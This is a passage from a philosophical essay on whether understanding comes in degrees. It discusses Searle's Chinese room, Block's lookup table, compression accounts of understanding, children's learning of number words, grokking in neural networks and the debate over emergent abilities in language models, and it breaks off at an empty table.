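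François Chollet, an AI researcher, objects to measuring skill alone. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given what it knew at the start, how much it practiced and how unfamiliar the task is. Suppose two programs play chess equally well, but one needed ten million practice games and the other a hundred. If they began with the same knowledge, the second is more intelligent by this definition. Chollet based the ARC puzzles, a widely used test of AI systems, on this idea.

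On Chollet's definition, the burglar shows more intelligence than the owner, because he worked out the number and she already had it. Search efficiency ranks the owner higher. If the worm's cells have an inherited response to overexcitation, they would likewise count as much less intelligent on Chollet's definition than a K of 21 suggests. Both measures are continuous, but they measure different things. Chollet also doubts that a universal scale makes sense, and thinks we should compare machines with people on tasks within the range of human abilities.

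### Objections to cognition in cells

Chis-Ciure and Levin answer three critics of the claim that cells think. The philosopher Fred Adams argued in 2018 that people who make this claim use words such as "memory" and "decision" in two senses. He said these people show that a cell has memory in the loose sense that past events affect what it does, then draw conclusions that hold only for memory in the full sense. In his view, full cognition requires states that are about something, can be false, and represent a thing in one way and not another. Kripke's Pierre, for example, thinks of one city both as "Londres" and as "London" without realizing they are the same place.

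Chis-Ciure and Levin reply that the flatworm's voltage pattern meets these conditions in a basic form. The pattern in a one-headed worm can stand for a two-headed body that doesn't yet exist, and tissue can misread such patterns. This is a reasonable answer to the first two conditions, though a thermostat's setting also stands for a temperature the room hasn't reached. It does little to meet the third, because no experiment they describe shows that the tissue represents the same body in two different ways, as Pierre represents London.

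The philosopher Carrie Figdor objected in 2022 that researchers ascribe mental functions to cells without regard to evolutionary history. A bee's wing and a bat's wing are both for flying, but they evolved separately, and a biologist who treated them as one trait would expect the wrong similarities. "Memory" in flatworm tissue and memory in a rat may be similarly unrelated. Chis-Ciure and Levin answer that such words are justified because they lead to discoveries, and that their models are based on measurements of particular organisms. A functionalist can add that a device for catching mice is a mousetrap whatever its history. Very different systems can therefore share a function, but researchers still have to check case by case whether a finding about memory in rats holds for worm tissue.

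The most damaging objection may be that single-celled organisms haven't been clearly shown to learn by association, as Pavlov's dogs did. In 2021, Loy and colleagues reviewed a century of experiments and found limited evidence, and other researchers had failed to repeat some of the results. Chis-Ciure and Levin concede that such experiments are difficult, and quote the biologist Lars Chittka's view that no clear line separates simple learning from cognition. Even if he is right, that doesn't show that single cells learn by association. Chis-Ciure and Levin also describe Pavlovian learning in networks of genes, but those networks were computer models. The objection doesn't apply to the amoeba's ability to follow a chemical, because following a signal doesn't require learning.

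### Whether a continuous number rules out a threshold

K varies continuously because it is the logarithm of a ratio of costs, and costs can differ by any amount. It would do so even if understanding began suddenly at some value, so its continuity doesn't show whether understanding has a sharp boundary. Likewise, people could discover the boiling point of water only by observing water, not by studying the scale on a thermometer.

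To look for a threshold in the same way, researchers would have to measure K across many systems in one problem space and separately test each system for another ability, such as noticing when its method has stopped working. If that ability improved steadily as K rose, that would be evidence against a threshold. If it appeared suddenly, there would be a threshold even though K is continuous. The amoeba and the flatworm provide only two data points, which come from different problem spaces.

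In 2022 Levin wrote that a minimal kind of goal-directedness runs through all of physics, but he now accepts a minimum for intelligence. In *Mind Everywhere*, Levin and Resnik (2026) deny that all matter has some intelligence and say that a system needs at least persistence and plasticity. Persistence means continuing towards a goal despite difficulties. Plasticity means reaching it from different starting points and being open to having the goal changed. They hold that a thermostat has both and granite has neither. The marble is harder to place because it rolls back after a nudge, reaches the bottom from anywhere on the rim, and settles somewhere new if we tilt the bowl. Their minimum seems to have borderline cases too.

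K can also fail to distinguish competence from comprehension. Ana has memorised the safe turns in the tunnels, while Carla knows why those turns are safe. Both have a K of about 3, since a random search would need 1,024 attempts on average. Their scores differ only if we also test them after the tunnels have changed.

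## The Chinese room and the lookup table

Instead of altering the tunnels to tell Ana and Carla apart, a questioner could ask each of them what she would do about a draught that came from a fan. Conversation is an easy way to present someone with an unfamiliar situation, and people have long used it to judge who understands.

René Descartes used conversation to separate people from machines in his *Discourse on the Method* (1637). He allowed that someone might build a machine that uttered words, or cried out when touched in a certain place. But he held that no machine could arrange words in new ways to answer whatever anyone said to it, as even very dull people can. He thought that reason works in every situation, while each part of a machine serves one particular action, so a machine that could respond to every situation would need more parts than anyone could fit into it.

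Turing predicted in 1950 that in about fifty years machines would imitate people well enough that an average judge, after five minutes of typed questions, would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of telling the machine from the person. In one of his imagined conversations, the respondent has written a sonnet beginning "Shall I compare thee to a summer's day", and the judge asks whether "a spring day" would do as well. The respondent replies that it wouldn't scan. The judge suggests "a winter's day", which would scan, and the respondent says that nobody wants to be compared to one. Turing pointed out that examiners use such questions to find out whether a student understands something or has learned it like a parrot.

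Descartes and Turing both made performance the mark of thought. Descartes took conversation as evidence of a soul, and Turing wanted his test to replace the question of whether machines can think. By that standard, there is a serious case that today's machines think. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument*, language models could by 2022 write college essays and pass entrance exams for graduate schools and the professions. John Searle's best-known argument, the Chinese room, attacks the standard.

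### Searle's argument

Searle's example in *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980) was a program by Roger Schank's group at Yale that answered questions about short stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, gets one burned to a crisp and storms out without paying. The story doesn't say whether he ate it, but the program could answer that he didn't, because it had stored information about what usually happens in restaurants.

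Searle imagines himself in a locked room, following such a program by hand. He knows no Chinese. He receives batches of Chinese writing, and rules in English tell him which shapes to hand back in response to which others. Unknown to him, the people outside call the batches a script, a story and some questions, and they call what he hands back answers. Yet his answers are as good as a native speaker's. He also answers questions about English stories, and he understands those.

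Dennett (1987), in *Fast Thinking*, quotes a later version of the argument in three premises:

1. Programs are purely formal. They specify what to do with symbols according to their shapes (syntax).
2. Syntax is not the same as meaning (semantics), and it is not enough for meaning.
3. Minds have contents that mean something.
4. Therefore, having a program is not enough for having a mind.

Few people would dispute premise 3. Premise 1 is close to a definition, although Dennett points out that it can mislead, because a running program, unlike one on a shelf, is a physical process with effects. The argument depends mainly on premise 2, which the room is meant to support, since the man has all the syntax but none of the meaning. But the room supports premise 2 only if nothing else in it understands Chinese either.

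Critics had told Searle that understanding comes in degrees, and that whether someone understands is sometimes a matter for decision. He agreed, giving his partial German as an example, but said his argument needs only some clear cases of understanding and some clear cases of its absence. So he doesn't need a sharp boundary, and can accept that the girl who is learning about doctors passes through years of borderline cases while still holding that lengthening a program brings a computer no closer to understanding.

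This answer works only if the room clearly lacks understanding. The man clearly doesn't understand Chinese, but it is less obvious whether the same is true of the man, the rules and the notes together, which hold a fluent conversation.

Searle thinks brains are machines, so he doesn't draw the line for understanding between the two. He thinks other materials might produce understanding too, just as something other than chlorophyll might carry out photosynthesis. They would need causal powers equal to the brain's, but he doesn't say what those powers are, so his account leaves open whether a system could have them to a slight degree.

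### Whether the whole room understands

The most common objection is the systems reply, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Room Argument* describes as the complaint that the story draws our attention to the wrong agent. On this view, the man is only a component, like a computer's processor, and the whole system may understand what he doesn't. Turing had already written a chess program for a person to carry out on paper. The person doesn't need to know the rules of chess, or even that the symbols stand for moves, but an opponent outside the room would still be playing a real game.

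Searle replies that the man could memorise the rules, do all the work in his head and leave the room. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't know the Chinese word for "hamburger".

Even if Searle doesn't understand Chinese, something in him might. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives Jack Copeland's example that parts of our brains solve the equations needed to catch a cricket ball, although most of us couldn't solve them ourselves. The philosopher David Cole suggests asking the room, in Chinese, how tall it is and what it had for breakfast. The answers would not be Searle's, so if anyone understood the questions, it would be a second person whose memories and opinions came from the program. In that case, we couldn't infer from Searle's ignorance of Chinese that this person didn't understand it, just as we can't infer that someone doesn't know Korean because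 their flatmate doesn't.

Searle thinks the systems reply begs the question, because the only reason to believe in this second person is that the right answers come out, and he disputes that right answers are enough. His objection is fair, but it leaves both sides without a proof. The systems reply shows that understanding could be present even though the man has none, but it gives no independent reason to think that it is.

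Searle also argues that if a subsystem understands merely because it turns inputs into outputs by a program, then his stomach understands too. This argument is less persuasive, because nobody can hold a conversation with a stomach, and anyone who wanted to read digestion as a series of answers would have to invent a code afterwards to fit, as with the wall that runs a word processor.

Other critics concede that the room doesn't understand and propose to improve it. Some suggest putting the computer in a robot, whose camera and arms would connect the word for "hamburger" with hamburgers. Searle observes that these critics are admitting that handling symbols is not enough. He then imagines himself inside the robot, where some of the Chinese symbols come from the camera without his knowing it, and he understands no more than before. Another suggestion is to simulate every synapse in a Chinese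 speaker's brain. Searle replaces the computer with a man who opens and closes valves in a huge set of water pipes, with one connection for each synapse, and says that the man and the pipes don't understand Chinese, either separately or together. In both answers, Searle again infers that the whole doesn't understand because the man doesn't. If Searle is nevertheless right about the pipes, neurons must have something that pipes don't, and calling it the power to cause understanding doesn't explain it.

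### How much the rules must contain

Dennett argued in *Consciousness Explained* (1991) that Searle's story persuades people because they picture a man with a few slips of paper. A program that could hold any conversation would need many layers of knowledge about the world, its own answers and what the other person is likely to say or want. Suppose the judge asks whether the man with the burned hamburger should have stayed if the waiter had offered him another, then whether it matters that he had ordered it well done, and finally whether her questions are getting tedious. To answer well, the program must keep track of restaurants, fairness, its own earlier replies and her mood. Searle describes only the man handling the slips and leaves out these layers of knowledge.

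The scale is also hard to imagine. Dennett cites an estimate by the neuroscientist Terrence Sejnowski that the brain carries out 10¹⁵ operations a second. A man who followed one rule a second would need about 32 million years to do what the brain does in one second. Dennett thinks speed matters because a creature that takes too long to work out what is about to hit it isn't intelligent in practice. If two machines run the same program and one is a million times faster, only the fast one can guide a body through the world. He even thinks it possible that no electronic computer could run the right program fast enough, but he maintains that the right programming is what could give something a mind.

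Searle answers that size makes no difference, because a person could follow any formal rules without understanding what they are for. In a 1995 exchange in The New York Review of Books, Dennett wrote that he had shown in 1987 that all three of the argument's premises are false when read in the way the argument requires. Searle replied that Dennett had taken the argument to be about consciousness when it was about meaning. He added that Dennett simply assumes anything that behaves as if it had a mind has one.

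Dennett's point about complexity weakens the evidence for premise 2, because our reaction to a man with slips of paper is a poor guide to a process that would take him millions of years. It doesn't refute the premise, since a large program might lack meaning as completely as a small one. To test Searle's charge that Dennett relies on behaviour alone, we need a different case, with perfect behaviour and the simplest possible inner workings.

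### A table of every conversation

The philosopher Ned Block supplied that test in 1981. Imagine that programmers write down every sensible conversation lasting up to, say, an hour. When the judge types a remark, the machine finds a conversation on the list that begins with it and types the next line. When she types again, the machine finds a conversation that begins with the whole exchange so far and does the same. Its replies always make sense because the list contains only sensible conversations. Block thought that such a machine would pass Turing's test with no more intelligence than a toaster, and that any intelligence it showed would belong to the programmers.

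Nobody could build the lookup table. An alphabet of 30 symbols (letters, a space and some punctuation) allows 30¹⁰⁰, or about 10¹⁴⁸, possible strings of 100 characters. The observable universe contains roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms, so each atom would have to store about 10⁶⁸ strings.

Most of these strings are gibberish, and Block's list leaves them out, but the number of sensible strings still grows quickly. Claude Shannon, who founded information theory, estimated that English carries around one bit per letter, so the number of sensible texts roughly doubles with each character. The list needs only one good reply to each remark, so its size depends only on how much the judge types. After about 266 characters, or some fifty words, which a moderately quick typist can type in little over a minute, the number of things she could sensibly have typed passes 10⁸⁰.

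Block's machine still counts against the idea that behaving intelligently is all it takes to be intelligent. If that idea were true, the machine would be intelligent by definition, even though nobody could build it. If Block is right that the machine is no more intelligent than a toaster, inner organisation matters as well. But his example does little to weaken conversation as evidence of intelligence. No lookup table in our universe could keep up a long and free conversation, so a machine that does so must work in some other way.

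A gradualist can accept all of this, because Block's machine has no simpler abilities from which its conversation could arise. The only connection between its replies about hamburgers and its replies about cheeseburgers is that the same programmers wrote both. Deleting one line would disrupt only the conversations that pass through it.

The example is more awkward for the view that understanding is only a matter of how well we can predict a system's behavior by taking the intentional stance. A judge who treated the machine as a rational agent would predict its replies very well for the whole hour. Dennett can answer that a machine that can't exist is a bad guide to what we should say about machines that can. He could also say, without giving up gradualism, that a system's inner patterns matter as well as the patterns in its behavior.

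Block's conclusion is much milder than Searle's, because it rules out only one extremely wasteful way of organising a machine, whereas Searle rules out every program as a sufficient basis for understanding. Some of the Chinese room's appeal may come from confusing it with a lookup table, since it is easy to picture Searle's rules as a long list of questions with an answer beside each.

### From a table to a rule

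Addition is simple enough to show what lies between a lookup table and a better method. A machine could add any two whole numbers from 0 to 999 by storing all 1,000 × 1,000 = 1,000,000 answers. It would never make a mistake on those sums, but it would have no answer for 1,000 + 1.

A machine that adds digit by digit, as children do at school, needs to store far less. It stores what to do for each pair of digits, with or without a carry, which takes 10 × 10 × 2 = 200 entries. For 478 + 356, it looks up 8 and 6 (write 4, carry 1), then 7 and 5 with a carry (write 3, carry 1), then 4 and 3 with a carry (write 8). The answer is 834. The same 200 entries work for numbers of any length, as long as the machine has somewhere to write.

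Several methods lie between these two or beyond them:

| Method | Entries | Longest numbers it can add |
|---|---|---|
| Every sum stored separately | 1,000,000 | Three digits |
| The same, but with 478 + 356 and 356 + 478 sharing an entry | 500,500 | Three digits |
| Blocks of three digits, with a carry | 2,000,000 | Any length |
| Blocks of two digits, with a carry | 20,000 | Any length |
| Single digits, with a carry | 200 | Any length |
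| Single binary digits, with a carry | 8 | Any length |

The adding circuit built from logic gates uses the method in the last row. The third row has twice as many entries as the first, yet it can add numbers of any length. The carry removes the limit by letting the machine reuse the same entries, so the table's small size is not the reason. Descartes argued that a machine would need a separate arrangement for each action, but he overlooked that a machine with few parts can handle unlimited cases if it can reuse those parts.

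The move from stored answers to a method can be gradual, even though the carry looks like a sharp step. Imagine 1,001 machines, numbered from 0 to 1,000, that add numbers of up to three digits. Machine *n* works out the sum digit by digit if the first number is smaller than *n*, and otherwise looks up the whole answer. Machine 0 looks up everything, and machine 1,000 looks up no whole answers. All of them give identical answers, and each differs from the next only in how it handles a single first number, so picking one as the first that adds by a rule would be arbitrary. People also fall in between, since many of us remember that 25 + 25 is 50 but have to work out 478 + 356. Even the pure digit method relies on a table, because children memorise sums like 7 + 5 = 12.

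Searle could say that understanding doesn't grow along this series. If the ten digits were unfamiliar squiggles, he could use the 200 entries without knowing that he was adding. But he would have a reasonable chance of finding out, because he might notice that one squiggle leaves every other unchanged, as zero does, and that the order of the two squiggles never matters. He couldn't learn from such patterns that a Chinese word means "hamburger". Searle would answer, correctly, that he would discover he was adding by thinking about the table, not by following it. But the patterns are still in the table, and someone who had the million answers in unfamiliar symbols would have to find them among 5,000 times as many entries.

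### Compression

The digit method is shorter than the list of answers because it uses what the sums have in common. Some computer scientists think that understanding is finding and using such shared patterns. The mathematician Gregory Chaitin wrote that "comprehension is compression", and Ilya Sutskever, a leading designer of language models, has argued that a network must learn about the world behind a text to predict its next word very well. To predict who the culprit is at the end of a detective story, for example, it would have to follow the clues.

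Queloz and Beckmann (2026), in *Why We Care About Understanding*, accept the connection but deny that the two are the same. They use a standard formula that works much like Dennett's test for a real pattern. A model M compresses some data D if

L(M) + L(D|M) < L(D)

Here L(D) is the number of bits it takes to store the data directly, L(M) is the number for the model, and L(D|M) is the number for whatever the model fails to predict. Better predictions make L(D|M) smaller, because we don't have to store what we can predict.

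For the million sums, each answer takes 11 bits, so L(D) is 11 million. The 200 entries take 5 bits each, or 1,000 bits. If we allow another 9,000 for the instructions, L(M) is 10,000. There are no exceptions, so L(D|M) is zero and the total is 1,100 times shorter than the list. The table for blocks of three digits takes 22 million bits, so it doesn't compress these sums at all. But it compresses the trillion sums of numbers with up to six digits almost a millionfold. Whether a method counts as compression depends on which cases we want it to cover.

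Queloz and Beckmann's main reservation is that compression always reflects a grasp of some structure, but possibly not the structure we care about. They therefore call it the "shadow" of understanding. In the sixteenth century, Tycho Brahe recorded the positions of the planets, and Johannes Kepler later summed up their motion in three laws. A stenographer could also have shortened Brahe's catalogue by writing it in shorthand. Kepler's laws predict where Venus will be next month, while the shorthand predicts only how such catalogues tend to be worded. A zip program is like the stenographer because it finds repeated strings and common letters without modelling what the text is about.

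The shortest description isn't always the most useful either. Logicians can define "and", "or", "not" and "if" using a single connective, "not both", written ↑, but "A or B" then becomes (A↑A)↑(B↑B). Similarly, the binary method of adding needs only eight entries, but it turns 478 into the nine digits 111011110.

On Queloz and Beckmann's definition, a cognitive system understands a domain if it has a mental model that is sensitive to the domain's structure and helps it predict and compress the data. The understanding is deeper if the model is more compact, more accurate or more widely applicable. They agree with Block that inner organisation matters. They suggest that we developed the concept of understanding because a record of past successes is slow to collect and is a poor guide to new cases, whereas a few good questions can quickly show whether someone has a model that will work in those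 cases. That would explain why Turing's examiner is effective with human students, and why Block's machine, which has the answers without the model, would deceive her.

By these standards, the digit method has more of something that matters to understanding than the table of a million answers does. It covers more cases with less material, and its mistakes form a pattern, which Queloz and Beckmann count as another sign of understanding. A misprint in the digit table's entry for 7 and 5 without a carry spoils at least 10,000 of the million sums, all for the same reason, while a misprint in the large table spoils only one.

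The digit method still can't explain the principle or handle "what if" questions, which are two of their other tests. Suppose we counted in eights, so that "14" meant one eight and four ones. A pupil who understands carrying can work out that 7 and 5 would now make "14", but somebody would have to write the machine a new table. One could say that the machine understands addition slightly, or that its table is too poor to count as a mental model, and the definition doesn't clearly settle which is right.

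Queloz and Beckmann apply the same approach to language models. They prefer to ask which structure a model has captured, because they think it is too crude to ask whether the model understands or merely compresses. The structure could be which words tend to follow which, the grammar of the language, or the relations among the things that the words describe. Searle would object that even a program whose inner structure matched restaurants perfectly would be about restaurants only for the people who use it. But researchers can investigate which structure a model has captured, and they can also look for the moment when a network that has memorised its answers switches to a rule.

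## Sudden steps in gradual learning

Aaron Sloman sees many discontinuities in the space of possible minds, points where a change to a design brings an ability that earlier designs lacked. A network that switches from recalling memorised answers to applying a rule may be crossing one of them.

Sloman (2008), in *Varieties of Metacognition in Natural and Artificial Systems*, suggests looking for "major design discontinuities" in evolution and comparing the designs before and after each one. Suppose, for example, that a heating control system has to cope with summer, winter and open windows. An engineer could keep adding rules to one controller, but it is often simpler to add a second mechanism that monitors the first and adjusts it when it does badly. The new system can correct its own rules, which the old one couldn't do at all. Sloman wants such comparisons to describe each design's strengths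 and weaknesses in various conditions, as a good consumer report does for products, and he doesn't think they have to end in a score.

But one design can turn gradually into another that differs from it in kind. A monitor that catches one fault in a hundred is barely better than none, and an engineer could improve it a little at a time. Sloman himself says that the higher layers of control in humans seem to develop over many years. To find out whether learners change suddenly, we have to watch them learn. Researchers have closely tracked children learning to count and small neural networks learning to add.

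### How children learn to count

At about age two, many children can recite "one, two, three, four, five" without knowing what the words mean. In the early 1990s, the psychologist Karen Wynn showed this by asking children to hand over a certain number of toys. Some who could recite the list couldn't reliably hand over one toy. Others gave one toy correctly but grabbed a handful for any larger number. Barner writes in *Language, procedures, and the non-perceptual origin of number word meanings* that children learn "two" six to nine months after "one", then learn "three", and that some probably learn "four" in the same way. During these stages, a child who has just counted six things correctly and is asked how many there are may start counting again or say another number.

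At around three and a half or four, children in the United States begin to count out seven toys when someone asks for seven. Psychologists say these children have grasped the cardinal principle, that the last word of a count gives the number of things. Children seem to learn the larger numbers together, since Barner reports that there don't appear to be children who can give five toys but no more.

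Susan Carey's explanation is that the child notices that "two" means one more than "one", and "three" one more than "two", and concludes that the whole list works this way. Piantadosi (2012) points out that if children only associated words with sets of objects, they should keep learning number words gradually instead of suddenly learning them as a system. *The Comparative Psychology of Intelligence* reports that, by contrast, when animals were taught symbols for numbers, learning the earlier ones did not make 5, 6 and 7 any easier to learn, though for a parrot called Alex the reason may have been that each new word was hard to pronounce.

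Barbara Sarnecka and Carey tested this explanation on 73 children aged two to four. In one task, an experimenter told the child how many things were in a box, added one more, and asked which of two numbers was now right. Children who could count out every number they were asked for did better than the rest. But Schneider, Pankonin and colleagues (2021) note in *Starting small* that even these children were right 67 per cent of the time for sets of four and five, when guessing would give 50 per cent. We would expect this result if about a third of them knew the answer and the others guessed, or if most of them had a weak grasp of it.

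*Does learning to count involve a semantic induction?* (Davidson, Eng and Barner, 2012) reports on 84 children who had all passed Wynn's test. The study tested whether they could tell which of two numbers in their own counting list was greater, and whether they knew that each number is one more than the number before it. Many children lacked one or both abilities. They did better with small numbers such as 5 than with numbers such as 25, even if they could count past 30. A child could therefore say "twenty-five, twenty-six" without knowing that 25 toys and one more make 26. Davidson and colleagues found little evidence for a single insight that covers the whole list.

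Children also grasp part of the idea before the apparent jump. Schneider and colleagues put plastic fish in a bowl for 76 children, 52 of whom had not yet passed Wynn's test, and asked what number they would have after adding one. Children could answer for familiar small numbers before they could count competently. They grasp the general rule only at about six. So the apparent jump at three and a half seems to be part of a process that takes several years.

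The way researchers score Wynn's test makes the step look steeper. In Schneider's study, a child passed by giving six toys correctly on at least two requests out of three. If a child's chance of giving six correctly rises from 20 to 80 per cent, her chance of passing rises from 10 to 90 per cent. The record shows only whether she passed. Wege, Bourque and colleagues (2025), in *Thirty Years of the Give-N Task*, reviewed 210 articles covering more than 15,000 children and found that the usual way of classifying children assumes they know a number word completely or not at all. Some researchers pass a child who can give four, while others require six or ten. Wege and colleagues also cite a recent study that found children who can give five but fail at six or seven, which Barner's account does not predict.

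Other work suggests that learning is slower. *Recognition of small numbers in subset knowers* reports that children who have not passed the test can, as a group, pick out sets larger than the numbers they reliably give. In *Acquiring the Cardinal Knowledge of Number Words*, Rousselle and Vossius repeated a modified version of Wynn's study with 213 Belgian children. FORRT's *Children's acquisition of the number words and the counting system*, an entry in a database of repeated studies, lists this as a failed replication because the children took far longer to learn than Wynn had assumed.

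The change from grabbing toys to counting them out is probably real, because children who count are about as accurate with large numbers as with small ones. But the change is in how they use a procedure, which Barner thinks they may still be following blindly. It is much harder to say when a child understands number. Jean Piaget argued that children have no concept of whole numbers until they are five or six, because younger children think that spreading out a row of objects changes how many there are (Carey et al., 2017). By contrast, Rochel Gelman and Randy Gallistel credited two-year-olds with the principles of counting.

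### A network that suddenly gets it right

Researchers can also look inside a neural network as it learns. Sometimes a network gets all its training examples right but fails on new ones, and starts getting the new ones right only after much more training on the same examples. Researchers call this delayed success grokking.

The best-known analysis is *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), in which Neel Nanda and colleagues studied a network trained on addition modulo 113. This works like adding hours on a clock whose hours run from 0 to 112, so 70 + 60 gives 17, because 130 is 17 hours past a full turn. There are 113 × 113 = 12,769 such sums, and the network saw about 30 per cent of them in training. It soon memorised those but got most of the others wrong. Thousands of rounds of training later, its score on the others rose sharply.

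Nanda and colleagues then worked out what the network had learned to do:

1. It turns each number into a rotation. On the simplest version of the clock, 70 is 70/113 of a full turn and 60 is 60/113.
2. It combines the two rotations into 130/113 of a turn, which points in the same direction as 17/113.
3. It tries turning back by each possible answer, and scores the answer by the cosine of the angle that remains. Turning back by 17 leaves no angle, so 17 gets the highest possible score, 1.

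With only one clock hand, 16 and 18 would score 0.998, almost as high as 17, which scores 1. The network therefore uses several hands that turn at different speeds. On a hand that turns 52 times as fast, 16 and 18 score −0.97. Some other wrong answers score high on that hand, but only 17 scores 1 on every hand.

Nanda and colleagues could follow the method as it formed once they knew which speeds the network used. They removed everything except those rotations and measured how well the network did without its memorised answers. They also removed only the rotations and measured how much worse it did on the training sums. Both measures showed steady progress while the score on new sums was still poor. The network memorised answers for roughly the first 1,400 rounds, then built the general method alongside them until about round 9,400. It lost most of the memorised answers by about round 14,000,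 and the score on new sums jumped during this last phase.

*A Toy Model of Universality* (2023), which repeated the result, explains why the jump comes so late. The memorised answers interfere with the general method, so the method helps with new sums only once it is strong enough to compete with them. Suppose, for example, that the general method gives the right answer 0 points at first and one more every 1,000 rounds, while leftover memories give a wrong answer 10 points at first and one fewer every 1,000 rounds. If the network chooses the answer with more points, it switches suddenly from wrong before round 5,000 to right after it, even though both scores change at a steady rate.

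More recent work has mostly reinterpreted these findings. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* describes the change as a shift from rote memorisation to principled understanding. It also reports Nanda's view that the general circuit (the part of the network that carries out the method) gradually strengthens as the memorised information disappears. Both descriptions can be right if the first compares the network before and after training and the second describes how it changed in between. However, "principled understanding" is a generous description of a network that can only add on a clock.

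Networks trained on this task don't all seem to find the same method. *Clustering and Alignment* (2024) reports that some use an algorithm called "Clock" and others use one called "Pizza", and that explaining in similar detail how training produces such algorithms is still an open problem. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) proposes that a single algorithm underlies the different solutions. If so, whether two networks have crossed the same discontinuity depends partly on how abstractly we describe what they do.

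### Jumps that come from the scoring

Large language models have also seemed to gain abilities suddenly as engineers made them bigger. In 2022, Jason Wei and colleagues called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. On a typical graph, models do no better than chance up to a certain size and then improve quickly. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives multi-step reasoning as an example.

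Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied in 2023 that many of these jumps come from how researchers score the answers. Suppose a model has the same chance of getting each step of a ten-step problem right, and its answer counts only if all ten steps are right.

| Chance of getting each step right | Average number of steps right | Chance that all ten are right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 5 | 0.001 |
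| 0.80 | 8 | 0.11 |
| 0.90 | 9 | 0.35 |
| 0.95 | 9.5 | 0.60 |
| 0.99 | 9.9 | 0.90 |

A researcher who looks only at the last column sees almost no ability at 0.50 and reliable ability at 0.99. Between 0.90 and 0.99, the average number of correct steps rises by less than one, while the chance of a correct answer goes from about a third to nine tenths. Scoring with partial credit shows steady improvement with no jump.

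The strict score is still right for some purposes. A ten-digit phone number with nine correct digits reaches the wrong person. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) argues that the dispute is also about what a score means for mastery of the task, and the survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) asks whether an ability still counts as emergent if it grows smoothly on a finer scale. I would say that such a model becomes useful suddenly, even though it changes gradually. A company deciding whether to use the model should care about when it becomes useful, while someone asking how minds arise should care about how it changes.

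A smoothly rising average can also hide sudden steps. Imagine a pupil who learns 100 facts, one a day, and knows each fact either perfectly or not at all. Her average score rises by one point a day, which doesn't show that she learned each fact suddenly. *Agentic Large Language Models* notes that measures such as a model's average error in predicting text improve smoothly with size. That average covers many things a model might learn, so it could easily hide sudden changes in some of them.

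### Jumps that remain on a finer scale

*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tests this criticism. It compares models by their error in predicting their training text, rather than by size, and tracks their results on two sets of multiple-choice questions. Besides counting how often a model's top choice is correct, it uses two continuous scores. The first is the probability the model gives to the right answer, and the second is the Brier score, which adds up the squared errors in the probabilities for all the options, so lower is better. A model that gives each of four options 25 per cent has a Brier score of 0.75, while one that gives the right option 40 per cent and the others 20 per cent each has a score of 0.48. On all three measures, performance began to improve when the prediction error fell below about the same level.

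This is good evidence that the scoring doesn't explain everything. But improvement can begin at a definite point and still be gradual, just as a runner starting from rest begins to move at a particular moment and still passes through every low speed. The scores also don't show whether something relevant had been building up inside the models before their answers improved, as it had in Nanda's network.

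*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) has stronger evidence of a gap. It compares networks that differ only in the random numbers used in training, and tests whether they can add longer numbers than those they practised on. The results fall into two clusters, with few networks in between. The clusters remain when the paper measures each network's worst error on any single symbol of the answer, which can vary continuously, so strict scoring alone doesn't explain them. An average over all the networks could hide this gap, as average ratings can in experiments on awareness. Averaging may also be another source of smooth curves, because if making a network larger only improves its chance of ending up in the better cluster, the average will rise gradually even though hardly any network is halfway.

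*Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) tracks several continuous measures during training, including the length of the words a model produces and the growth of its vocabulary, and finds that they change abruptly at the same time. The paper takes this as a sign that the model has reorganised itself. A model that starts to spell whole words correctly would probably change its word lengths and its vocabulary together, so the agreement between these measures is weaker evidence than it seems. Abrupt changes in continuous measures still count against the idea that all such jumps come from pass-or-fail scoring, and Schaeffer and colleagues had allowed that some jumps might be genuine.

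### Whether the system or only the measure jumps

If giving partial credit for the same answers removes a jump, the jump came only from the measure and gives no reason to doubt gradualism. If the jump remains, the next step is to look for earlier changes inside the system. Nanda's network did become able to answer new sums over a fairly short period, but its method had been forming for thousands of rounds. For most of that time, it was a borderline case of a system that adds by a rule, because the rule was partly in place but memorised answers outweighed it.

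The two clusters of networks are harder to reconcile with the view that abilities always grow evenly. They fit Sloman's view better, since a network can seemingly settle into one way of adding or another, with little in between. But training changes each network a little at a time, so a network in the better cluster presumably got there by small steps. Dennett can accept this too, because he expects small steps to lead up to plateaus.

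A sudden jump would threaten gradualism only if many abilities appeared together, with no earlier signs of them, in a system that had understood nothing before. The networks gained a single skill. The children who suddenly start counting out toys already have minds, have known some number words for months, and will need a couple more years to learn how the rest of the number list works.

Nanda's result also shows that a test can easily miss an ability that is still forming. Someone who tested the network on new sums at round 9,000 would have concluded that it had only memorised its answers, even though much of the general method had already formed.

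## What tests of language models can show

A test can miss a fully formed ability as well as one that is still forming, and it can also suggest an ability that isn't there. In 1965, the linguist Noam Chomsky distinguished speakers' knowledge of their language, which he called "competence", from their use of that knowledge on a particular occasion, which he called "performance". A tired man who gets lost in his own sentence hasn't forgotten English grammar. Dennett uses "competence" differently, so "capacity" is a clearer word for what Chomsky meant. The psychologist Chaz Firestone applied the distinction to machines in 2020. According to *Agentic Large Language Models*, he argued that comparisons between people and machines should respect it.

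*Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (Millière and Rathkopf, 2024) defines performance and capacity without assuming that machines know anything. Performance is how closely a system's behaviour matches a standard of success, and capacity is its ability to meet that standard in ideal conditions. A student may perform well without the capacity by cheating, or perform badly despite having it because of panic.

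### Two ways to misread a result

We can therefore wrongly credit a system with a capacity because it passed a test, or wrongly deny that it has the capacity because it failed. The likelihood of each mistake depends on how often systems with the capacity pass and how often systems without it pass. Suppose 80 per cent of pupils who understand fractions pass a test, and 10 per cent of pupils who don't understand them also pass. A pupil who understands fractions is then eight times as likely to pass as one who doesn't, and a pupil who doesn't is 4.5 times as likely to fail (90 ÷ 20) as one who does. The other rows use invented figures for tests that have gone wrong.

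| Test | Pass rate with the capacity | Pass rate without it | A pass favours the capacity by | A failure counts against it by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
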